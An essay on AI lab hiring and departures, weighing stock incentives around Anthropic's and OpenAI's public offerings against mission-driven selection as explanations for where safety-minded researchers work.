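A single refusal can be a poor guide to whether someone will later join a lab. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a Meta package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October. He may have had a better offer, or he may have changed his mind about his own company's prospects.

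A resignation is better evidence of conviction when the person gives up stock without taking a better-paid job. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, after four months there. He told Axios that employees have to stay for six months before any stock vests, so he left with none. If money had been his main concern, he could have waited another eight weeks. His resignation is good evidence of conviction, but he probably didn't learn that conviction at Anthropic so quickly. It also left the company with one fewer employee willing to lose money over safety.

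### The pull of stock before a public offering

Money may also explain why Google researchers moved to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, June 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper.

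Business Insider's explanation, as summarized by the Chinese news site Ifeng, was that talent goes where stock has the most room to rise. Google pays researchers largely in shares, and the company was already worth more than $4 trillion, so its valuation would have to exceed $12 trillion for those shares to triple. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in the funding round before it filed confidentially for its public offering, according to Fortune. Shazeer had already profited from one such move. He left Google in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, made hundreds of millions of dollars when Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back, and joined OpenAI about 20 months later.

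The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan listed the appeal of stock in companies about to go public among the reasons people were leaving. They also mentioned low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft. The timing fits the stock explanation, since according to Keenable, all six reported moves to OpenAI and five of the seven to Anthropic happened in 2026. But Google's models were also falling behind that year, and ambitious researchers might have left for that reason even if every lab had paid the same.

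Anthropic's public offering on November 19 created a better test. New recruits can no longer get pre-IPO stock there, but they still can at OpenAI, which Parekh (2026) expects to go public in 2027. If that stock was the main attraction, a growing share of DeepMind's leavers should now choose OpenAI over Anthropic. If they mainly wanted Anthropic's mission or the people there, the proportions should stay about the same. The comparison would work best over a few months in which neither lab had a scandal or a much better model than the other.

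The offering also tests why people stay. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. By then, Anthropic's employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, although early employees have far more than most. On the first day of trading, Palazzolo asked, *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

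People will leave after the offering for different reasons. Someone who quits to enjoy the money was probably waiting for it, but someone who quits to fund safety research may be more devoted to the mission than those who remain. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already sold $14 billion in stock by June, so many could have left earlier with a good deal of cash. The people worth watching are those whose vested stock could support them for the rest of their lives. They have little financial reason to stay, though status and the excitement of the work might still keep them.

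### Is selection a rival to culture or part of it?

If Anthropic's staff were already cautious when they arrived, one could argue that its culture has done nothing. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a departing employee's farewell, praises colleagues at Open Philanthropy "who care so deeply about making the world a better place." Anthropic can hardly take credit for values that this recruit brought from a previous job. On this view, the lab's apparent culture is just the character of the people who work there, and they would behave much the same anywhere else.

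Sorting also doesn't make the industry as a whole more careful. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers, 50 of them cautious. If 20 cautious researchers move from the second lab to the first and 20 less cautious ones move the other way, the first will have 70 cautious researchers and the second 30. A survey would show a 40-point difference in culture, but the two labs together would still have 100 cautious researchers. If the second lab is more likely to cause a disaster, the moves may have made everyone less safe.

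The opposing view is that hiring is one of the main ways a culture survives. A lab's norms influence who applies, who interviews the candidates, what the interviewers ask and which answers they like. Meyer, in *Mission as Management*, argues that Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon showed people who cared about such questions where to apply, and that pay can't produce the same advantage. His main evidence is the support Anthropic received from rivals' employees, but as far as is known, most of them stayed at their companies. The mechanism is still plausible, and a company that more than doubles its staff in a year may have no other way to keep its habits.

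The distribution of cautious researchers between labs can also matter, even if their total number stays the same. In Granovetter's model, people act once enough others have done so. Fifty cautious researchers at a lab might each wait for someone else to object, while 70 might include enough people willing to go first. Moving 20 people to the lab could then change what the other 50 do, which would be an effect of the lab as well as of selection.

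How to treat selection depends on the question. To find out whether a job at Anthropic makes researchers more careful, a study has to separate the job's effect from differences in who joins and stays. But selection is part of the answer to whether Anthropic will still be careful in five years, as long as the company's norms are what keep attracting careful people. If high pay or the best models attract them instead, the selection comes from structure, and the mix of people will change when the pay or the models do.

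Hiring now affects Anthropic's formal structure as well. According to Anthropic's registration statement, employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that has no economic value but carries votes on limited matters. The founders need employees' votes to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the people who pass the culture interview will help decide how much power the trust keeps.
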